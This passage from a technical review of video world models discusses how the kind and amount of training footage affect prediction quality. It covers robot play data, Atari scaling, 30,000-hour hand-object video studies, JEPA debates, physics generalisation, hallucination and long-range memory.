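DreamZero was tested as a controller, so its scores are indirect evidence about world models. *PlayWorld*, which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, measures the predicted video itself. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) set up a robot arm that collects its own training data. A vision-language model generates a task based on a view of the table, such as pushing an object forward, and an existing controller attempts it. Small changes in the task's wording alter the controller's behavior, producing slips, collisions and missed grasps. The system can run unsupervised for up to eight hours.

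The team compared this robot play with demonstrations by people operating the arm and with free play by the same method. All models started from the same weights, pretrained on the DROID robot dataset. The test contained over 500 clips of successes and five kinds of difficult interaction: missed grasps, slides, slips, deformations and collisions. The last column averages LPIPS, an error measure based on image features, over those five kinds of interaction.

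| Training footage | LPIPS on successes | LPIPS on difficult interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.076 |

Replacing demonstrations with the same number of hours of robot play cut the error on difficult interactions by 13% and the error on successes by 2%. Collecting five times as much robot play cut the error on difficult interactions by 4% and the error on successes by 13%. In this experiment, the model's predictions of failures improved more with a different kind of footage than with more of the same kind. Additional human data brought only marginal gains.

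Not every kind of variety helped. Yin and colleagues also used the models to predict the success rates of 18 robot controllers. The model trained on human play did worst, even though people had interacted with the objects freely. They suggest that the human movements were too unlike those of the controllers. The model trained on robot play did best, perhaps partly because its training data came from a controller. Its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones.

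A further experiment varied the share of the available objects used in training, then tested the model on objects it had never encountered.

| Share of training objects | LPIPS, new fruit | LPIPS, new blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| 33% | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| 66% | 0.076 | 0.068 |
| 100% | 0.071 | 0.064 |

Adding more objects improved results at every step, which suggests that the model learns something general about contact. The first third of the objects accounted for about 70% of the total improvement for fruit and 78% for blocks. Part of that early gain may come from the model adapting to the laboratory and cameras. The hours of data may also have risen with the number of objects, in which case the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety. The experiment took place in a controlled laboratory, so it is unclear whether the same gains would appear in homes.

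### Training on 26 games together

Variety can also change whether a larger model helps. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models for Atari*, trained world models on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 recorded steps, or about two hours of play, per game. The recordings began with mostly random actions and gradually shifted to those of a skilled agent.

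Kim first trained separate models for each game, with between 6 million and 300 million parameters. The effect of size varied greatly.

| Effect of a larger model | Number of games | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | 12 | Assault |
| Almost no change | 6 | Freeway |
| Worse predictions | 6 | Amidar |
| Worse, then better again | 2 | Pong |

In Amidar, the best models had 8 to 12 layers. A 96-layer model fit its training data almost perfectly but did worse on held-out play because it overfitted, memorising details that don't recur. Overfitting also affected agents trained inside the models. In Amidar and Qbert, agents trained in a well-sized model scored higher in the real game than agents trained in a larger one.

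Kim then trained single models on all 26 games, the largest with about 1.2 billion parameters. Once a model was large enough to fit the combined data, making it larger improved its predictions or left them unchanged in every game. Kim explains that the variety of games helps prevent overfitting to any one of them.

That explanation is plausible, but the joint models also had 26 times as much data, about 52 hours instead of two. More footage of a single game might have reduced overfitting as well. Models of the same size trained on one game made better predictions for that game than the joint model did. Every test game was also a training game, so the study does not show that joint training helps with a new one.

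### Which comparisons change data alone

Researchers can attribute an improvement to footage only if they keep training computation the same. The comparisons above differ in how well they meet this condition. Two earlier experiments met it: Gao and colleagues' comparison of DreamDojo's mixtures, and Garrido and colleagues' test of latent actions in planning. Neither found a clear benefit from a larger pool.

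| Comparison | What changed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: 5,500 or 55 unique hours | Unique footage | Same |
| DreamZero: varied or repetitive | Kind of footage | Same |
| DreamZero: 5 or 14 billion parameters | Model size and base model | Higher for the larger model |
| *Bleeding Edge* and driving scaling laws | Model size and exposure | Rises with both |
| Atari: larger models for one game | Model size | Rises |
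| Atari: one game or all 26 | Variety and total data | Probably higher for all 26 |
| PlayWorld: demonstrations or robot play | Kind of footage | Not reported for each version |
| DYNA-2: 1,000 to a million hours | Unique footage | Not given in the public summaries |

The missing figure for DYNA-2 affects how useful its curve is to a developer. If Dyna trained for longer on the larger sets, the extra training could explain some of the improvement. The driving experiment suggests that a developer might then get part of the same benefit by making more passes through a smaller collection, which requires more computing time but no new recordings.

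## Where more footage has stopped helping

DYNA-2's errors were still falling slightly at a million hours, but they are averages over predicted actions, so they do not show which parts of an interaction a model predicts well. Dong and colleagues scored hands and handled objects separately in models trained on up to 30,000 hours of head-camera video from Mecka. Hand prediction came close to its limit, while object prediction improved slowly and seems to be levelling off far below it.

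### From 300 to 30,000 hours

The team trained three versions of Nvidia's Cosmos 3: Edge (4 billion parameters), Nano (16 billion) and Super (64 billion). Each model receives one frame, a text description and the person's movements, and generates the next 1.6 seconds of video. The movements are 159 numbers per frame, describing the camera, wrists, finger joints, elbows and shoulders.

The team trained on clips in a fixed order that kept the mix of places nearly constant, and saved each model after 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 hours. Each smaller set is therefore part of the larger ones. The model processes each sample once, so more footage also means longer training. The hours are nominal, since the full run's 33.5 million short samples total about 15,800 hours of video.

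The test consists of 150 clips from other cameras, sites and people, scored by SCS, the average overlap between predicted and real outlines. To find the highest possible score, the team restarted the tracking software from different frames of the same video and compared the outlines. The outlines overlapped by 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

With the ordinary action input, the hand score rose by 0.12 over the first tenfold increase in footage and by 0.06 over the second. The fitted curve levels off at 0.811. Nano's object score rose by 0.14 in total without slowing, so the team could not estimate its limit. Part of that rise probably came from more accurate hand placement, since a cup held by a misplaced hand is also misplaced.

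### Skeleton conditioning

To separate the two, the team made the hands easy to predict. Normally the network has to learn how joint positions in space correspond to places in the picture. Skeleton conditioning does this calculation in advance. A joint $X$ metres to the right of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres in front of it appears

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

pixels to the right of the image centre, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a fingertip 0.1 metres to the right and 0.5 metres away appears 100 pixels from the centre.

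For every frame, software draws the hands' joints and bones on a black background, with a different colour for each finger and darker shades for greater distance. The model's autoencoder compresses this drawing the same way it compresses video, and the network adds each patch of the compressed drawing to the matching patch of the scene. The drawing represents the action by showing where the hands will go, but it contains no information about the objects.

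With 300 hours of footage, Nano with skeletons matched the hand score that ordinary Nano reached at about 15,000 hours. The remaining footage added 0.06 to the score. The fitted limit was 0.800, close to the earlier 0.811, so the skeleton drawings let the model approach the limit with much less footage but didn't raise it.

The hands are nearly right at every dataset size, so the object scores mostly reflect how accurate the objects are. The first two scores in this table are calculated from the gains in the paper.

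| Hours of footage | Object score, Nano with skeletons |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.436 |
| 3,000 | 0.492 |
| 10,000 | 0.513 |
| 30,000 | 0.527 |

Dong and colleagues fit a limit of 0.565 to the object scores. That is 63% of the measurable maximum, compared with 86% for hands. They also tested whether the drawings made the network learn less about objects, by removing the drawings from a random quarter of the training clips. The object score was slightly lower, 0.509 instead of 0.513.

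### How firmly the scores fix the limit

The saturating curve from the scaling experiments, $S(D)=S_\infty-cD^{-\alpha}$, can be fitted to these numbers by hand. Under this curve, each tenfold increase in footage brings a fixed fraction $r$ of the previous gain. The gains were 0.056 and then 0.035, so

$$r=\frac{0.035}{0.056}=0.625$$

All the later gains together come to

$$0.035\,(r+r^2+r^3+\dots)=0.035\times\frac{0.625}{0.375}\approx0.058$$

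which puts the limit at 0.527 + 0.058 = 0.585. The paper's fit, which uses all five dataset sizes, gives 0.565. Curves with either limit pass within about 0.003 of every score in the table, so the data barely distinguish them.

The limit from the hand calculation is very sensitive to small errors in the scores. At 10,000 hours, the object score varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.004. Raising the 3,000-hour score by that amount would give a limit of 0.560, and lowering it by the same amount would give 0.644.

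The practical conclusion does not depend on the exact limit. Even if the gains stopped shrinking and every further tenfold increase in footage added 0.035, raising the object score from 0.527 to 0.80, the limit for hands, would take 7.8 tenfold increases. That would require about 1.9 trillion hours of footage, or roughly 230 hours from every person on Earth.

Training time grew with the amount of footage, which adds further uncertainty. Dong and colleagues point out that the smaller sets' scores are therefore further below what they could reach. Training every version fully would raise these scores most, flatten the curve and lower the fitted limit. On the other hand, the model made only one pass through the footage, and the team did not test whether several passes through the same 30,000 hours would help with objects.

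### What a larger model adds

Super has four times as many parameters as Nano and shares its design. Hand scores were almost the same, but the fitted object limit was 0.034 higher, which left a gap of 0.205 to the limit for hands. If every quadrupling added 0.034, closing the gap would take

$$\frac{0.205}{0.034}\approx6\ \text{quadruplings},\qquad 4^6=4{,}096$$

A model 4,096 times the size of Super would have about 262 trillion parameters. Dong and colleagues call this a lower bound, because the gain from each quadrupling may shrink.

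The estimate depends on a single difference between two fitted limits, and the uncertainty in each limit is about as large as that difference. At 0.05 per quadrupling of model size, the model would need to be about 300 times larger than Super, and at 0.02, more than a million times larger. Even the smaller of these would have about 19 trillion parameters, which is impractical for a simulator that has to respond quickly.

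### More noise where things move

Dong and colleagues then added extra noise to the regions of the training video that contain moving objects. They did this because, when an object is still faintly visible through the noise, the network can restore it from its appearance without learning how the hand moved it.

To find these regions, software follows 256 points through each clip in three dimensions, which separates real movement from the camera's. It then selects moving points near the hands. If $M$ is the resulting score for a region, from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the ordinary noise level, the new level is

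$$\sigma'=\sigma+0.65\,M\min(\sigma,\,1-\sigma)$$

At $\sigma=0.5$ and $M=1$, the region is 82.5% noise instead of 50%. The network still receives 0.5 as the stated noise level, and the team rescales the training target so that a correct prediction gives the same clean video.

| Training method at 10,000 hours | Hands | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Skeletons only | 0.779 | 0.513 |
| With PhysisForcing, an earlier method for improving physics | 0.780 | 0.515 |
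| With errors in moving regions weighted more heavily | 0.781 | 0.516 |
| With extra noise in random regions | 0.781 | 0.517 |
| With extra noise in moving regions | 0.786 | 0.526 |
| With extra noise and extra weight in moving regions | 0.788 | 0.532 |

The random regions are a good control because they show that the location of the noise matters. PhysisForcing was designed for fixed cameras and mostly visible objects, which may explain why it had little effect on video from a camera on a moving head.

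At 30,000 hours, the full method scored 0.546 on objects, compared with 0.527 for skeletons alone. According to the hand-fitted curve, ordinary training would need about seven times as much footage for the same gain. The change is therefore a very efficient way to improve object scores, although they remain far below hand scores.

### A simulated humanoid

Dong and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to a robot by fine-tuning three versions of Nano on 11 tasks performed by a simulated humanoid. One started from Nvidia's released weights and another from ordinary pretraining on the 30,000 hours. The third used skeletons and the new training method in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

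| Measure | Released Cosmos 3 | Pretrained on human video | Pretrained with skeletons and the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Agreement with the simulator about success | 67% | 71% | 81% |

Ordinary pretraining on human video helped on average, but the object score fell on 4 of the 11 tasks. Much of the benefit was faster learning. The version pretrained on human video scored 0.14 higher on objects than the released model after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, but only 0.05 higher after 9,000. All three versions scored higher on objects than in the human test, which the team attributes to the simulator's large, rigid objects.

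The last row of the table is weak evidence. One reviewer judged 42 short clips, so the difference between 67% and 71% is two clips. The simulator's own video showed success in 86% of the clips, so always answering "success" would have matched the simulator more often than the best model did.

### What one frame cannot show

Some of the failures on human video are clear mistakes. In the team's examples, a rigid board stretches, a spoon stays on the table when a hand lifts it, and a cucumber vanishes after the hand moves away. Others may be unavoidable, because one frame does not show an object's weight or stiffness and the hand covers the point of contact.

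Part of the gap between 0.565 and 0.90 may come from the test itself. The 0.90 figure allows for tracking errors, but not for futures that nobody could predict from the first frame, and the best score possible from one frame is unknown. Repeating the test with several earlier frames would show how much of the gap comes from missing information.

Dong and colleagues also caution that the training footage and test clips all came from one collection protocol, and that 150 clips is a small test. They argue that collecting more video will not be enough on its own to make object prediction good enough, though they do not argue against collecting more, since both scores were still rising at 30,000 hours.

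### The dispute over predicting pixels

Researchers disagree about what such a plateau means. Some argue that models have kept improving with more data and parameters, so developers should keep scaling both. The computer scientist Yann LeCun objected in 2022 that predicting observations directly is the wrong task. As Dong and colleagues describe the criticism, a pixel loss assigns a network's capacity to something based on how much of the picture it fills and how predictable it is, regardless of whether it matters to the action.

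The proposed alternative is to predict representations with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), as V-JEPA 2 does. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), these representations can leave out texture and lighting that may not matter to the action. However, they may also leave out physical contact that is important but hard to predict.

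In the 30,000-hour study, objects lagged far behind hands, as LeCun's objection predicts. But objects' hidden surfaces and unknown weights could produce the same pattern. The experiment with weighted errors also counts against the simplest version of the objection. If objects suffered mainly because they fill few pixels, counting errors there up to three times as heavily should have helped, and it barely did. The success of extra noise fits a different explanation, that the network relies on visible appearance when it should be predicting movement.

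The study cannot settle the dispute because it did not include a JEPA model for comparison. Its measure requires rendered video, which JEPA models do not produce. Researchers would need to train both kinds of model on the same footage and compare them on a task both can perform, such as predicting an object's future position.

Other evidence is mixed. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) looked for physical information inside video generators. The researchers ran the denoising process backward from real videos, recorded the network's internal activity, and trained simple linear classifiers to separate possible events from impossible ones. On two benchmarks, the classifiers averaged 81.27% for a small Wan model and 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Classifiers applied to the compressed video before it entered the generator scored 50%, no better than guessing.

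This is evidence against the claim that generative training fails to learn physical structure. However, the models differ in training data as well as objective, and recognising an impossible event is easier than predicting where a pushed cup will stop. A generator can also contain information about physical structure and still produce impossible video. In support of the claim, Wang and colleagues cite a probing study which found that latents carry information relevant to actions because of training to predict, not to reconstruct.

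Changing the training objective would not remove the need for varied footage. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which trains a JEPA model directly from images, lists the model's dependence on data with sufficient coverage as a limitation. The survey *World Models* (2026) raises the broader, still open question of whether any model can learn how an environment works from passive video alone, or must also act in it.

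### Learning a law or copying a case

In real footage, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a physical rule or remembers a similar clip, so Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used simple simulations in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators from scratch on coloured balls that moved steadily, collided or fell in an arc, then tested them on speeds and sizes inside and outside the training range.

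For steady motion, a 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had a speed error of 0.012 inside the training range, which was almost perfect because measuring the real videos gave an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the model's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce this kind of error. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

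The errors suggest that the models were copying training examples. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes reversed a slow ball's direction, apparently because the closest training example moved the other way. Another model was trained only on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests that began with a blue ball or a red square, it turned the blue ball into a square or the red square into a ball.

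New combinations of familiar objects were much easier for the models. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight types of object, four at a time, which gives 70 possible combinations. People then judged the models' videos of ten combinations that had been left out of training.

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Physically wrong videos |
|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 18% |
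| 456 million | 60 | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 24% |

All the models trained for the same number of steps, but the number of different videos rose with the number of combinations. In the collision tests, the models also performed well at speeds that were missing from the training data but lay between speeds it included. For a developer, this favours footage that extends to both ends of the range of conditions in which the model will be used over more footage from the middle of that range.

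These models were small and had no pretraining on web video. Two years later, Li, Wang and colleagues tested six large pretrained generators in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026). They fine-tuned each on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, using an ordinary flow-matching loss that contains no physical equations.

A real pendulum swings more slowly when it swings further. Its period is approximately

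$$T(\theta_0)=T_n\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the largest angle in radians and $T_n$ is the period for tiny swings. Between 10 and 60 degrees, the period grows by 7.1%. This correction made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, yet five of the six generators reproduced it when given two seconds of earlier video.

The generators also handled pendulum lengths outside the training range. The training lamps had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the test included 0.70 and 1.76 metres. In all 36 fits, Wan's lamps swung with periods correctly beyond the training range, shorter at 0.70 metres and longer at 1.76. Two models trained without a pretrained generator did so in only 14 to 18 fits. Those two models had about half of Wan's error on clips similar to the training set, so accuracy on familiar footage was a poor predictor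 of performance at new lengths.

Pretraining therefore seems to help a model go beyond its examples, which weakens the case for applying Kang and colleagues' result to current systems. But the new lengths differed from the nearest training lengths by only 14% to 17%. The results also depended on the starting information. From a single frame at 45 or 60 degrees, only Wan reproduced the longer period, and only in three of four random seeds. Hunyuan's lamp hung motionless at 60 degrees. Dong and colleagues' models also start from one frame, so a similar difficulty may explain some of their object errors.

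Brief impacts remained a problem even with more history. Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan on video of a block that rocks and hits the floor. The block's rotation should slow suddenly at each impact, but the model predicted a drop only 31% as large as the real one. The autoencoder preserved the impact when it compressed real video, so the generator was responsible for the loss. Hands touching objects produce many equally brief events.

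Larger models do not necessarily get basic quantities right either. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) estimates gravity from the time $t$ a ball takes to fall a height $h$, as $g=2h/t^2$. Every generator in the study made balls fall too slowly, and the larger ones were further from the real value than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning a small added network on just 100 sequences brought Wan closer to the real value. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that when several physical laws apply in turn, models often fail to carry the position or speed produced by one event into the next.

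### Gaps in coverage

A large collection can still contain very little footage of a particular situation. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied how world models behave in such situations, using 427 hours of simulated play and robot control across 210 tasks. They trained a 350-million-parameter model of the Dreamer 4 type on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing. They define a hallucination as output that looks plausible but differs from what the environment would do.

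They distinguish three kinds and give a warning signal for each, none of which requires the correct answer.

| Failure | Example | Warning signal |
|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder redraws the scene wrongly | An unfamiliar maze appears with the walls of a familiar one | The predicted latent changes when decoded and encoded again |
| The model ignores the action | Shuffling the commands barely changes the error | The estimate keeps changing between denoising steps |
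| The rollout departs from the rules | The ball in *Pong* returns to play after a point | Different random seeds give different futures |

All three signals correlated strongly with rollout quality on unused clips (absolute correlations of about 0.80). Errors were concentrated in rarely visited states, such as positions near the edge of a map.

Sometimes the dataset already contains the needed footage, but training samples it too rarely. The 20 longest tasks supplied 26% of the frames, while the 20 shortest supplied 0.7%. Sampling every task equally improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels over the base model and made predictions more sensitive to actions. This model also trained for longer, so the extra steps may account for part of the gain.

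For the ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 recordings per task in several ways, fine-tuned the model on each set, and used it to plan. One collection method, called curiosity, involves choosing actions for which the first warning signal is high. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

| New recordings | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| The agent stands idle | 0.163 |
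| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert play | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |

Adding footage of idle or random behaviour gave worse results than adding none. The scores come from three attempts per task, so small differences mean little, but the choice of footage clearly mattered more than its amount.

Broad pretraining also helped with the first kind of failure. Before fine-tuning, the model's own autoencoder reconstructed images from the new tasks with a PSNR of 17.3 decibels. Wan 2.1's autoencoder, which was trained on far more varied data, reached 36.6 decibels without fine-tuning.

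Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their experiments support this for small models in simulated worlds, but they did not vary model size, so they could not compare its effect with that of coverage. Dong and colleagues' footage covers 32,051 tasks and the object scores still level off, which suggests that coverage is only part of the explanation for real objects.

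### Events that depend on the distant past

A world model can also fail because the information it needs is no longer in its input. In *Pokémon Emerald*, the player's choice of first Pokémon affects what appears on screen hours later. If the frames still in the model's input do not reveal that choice, the model can only assign a probability to each option. Training on more recordings would make those probabilities more accurate but could not show which Pokémon this player chose.

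*PokéWorld* (Hwang, Shin and Park, 2026) tested this with gameplay annotated from the game's internal state. After standard training, the model recalled the partner correctly 31% of the time, about what guessing among the game's three choices would achieve. It scored 1% on a test of whether story events agree with what the player has already done.

Their alternative starts with ordinary training on short clips. The next stage carries the model's internal state through whole playthroughs so that it can retain facts from much earlier. In the last stage, the model continues from its own frames after two different histories that require different outcomes. For example, a story event should happen after one history but not the other. The model therefore needs the history to predict correctly, much as it needs the action to predict OnlineWM's paired outcomes.

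With the same footage, base network and amount of training, partner recall rose to 91% and the history score to 86%. The tests began from recorded play, so they do not show whether the model could track facts correctly over hours of its own predictions. The model also covers only one game, up to the first badge. But the comparison isolates the training method unusually well, and the gain is far larger than any the 30,000-hour study got from adding video.
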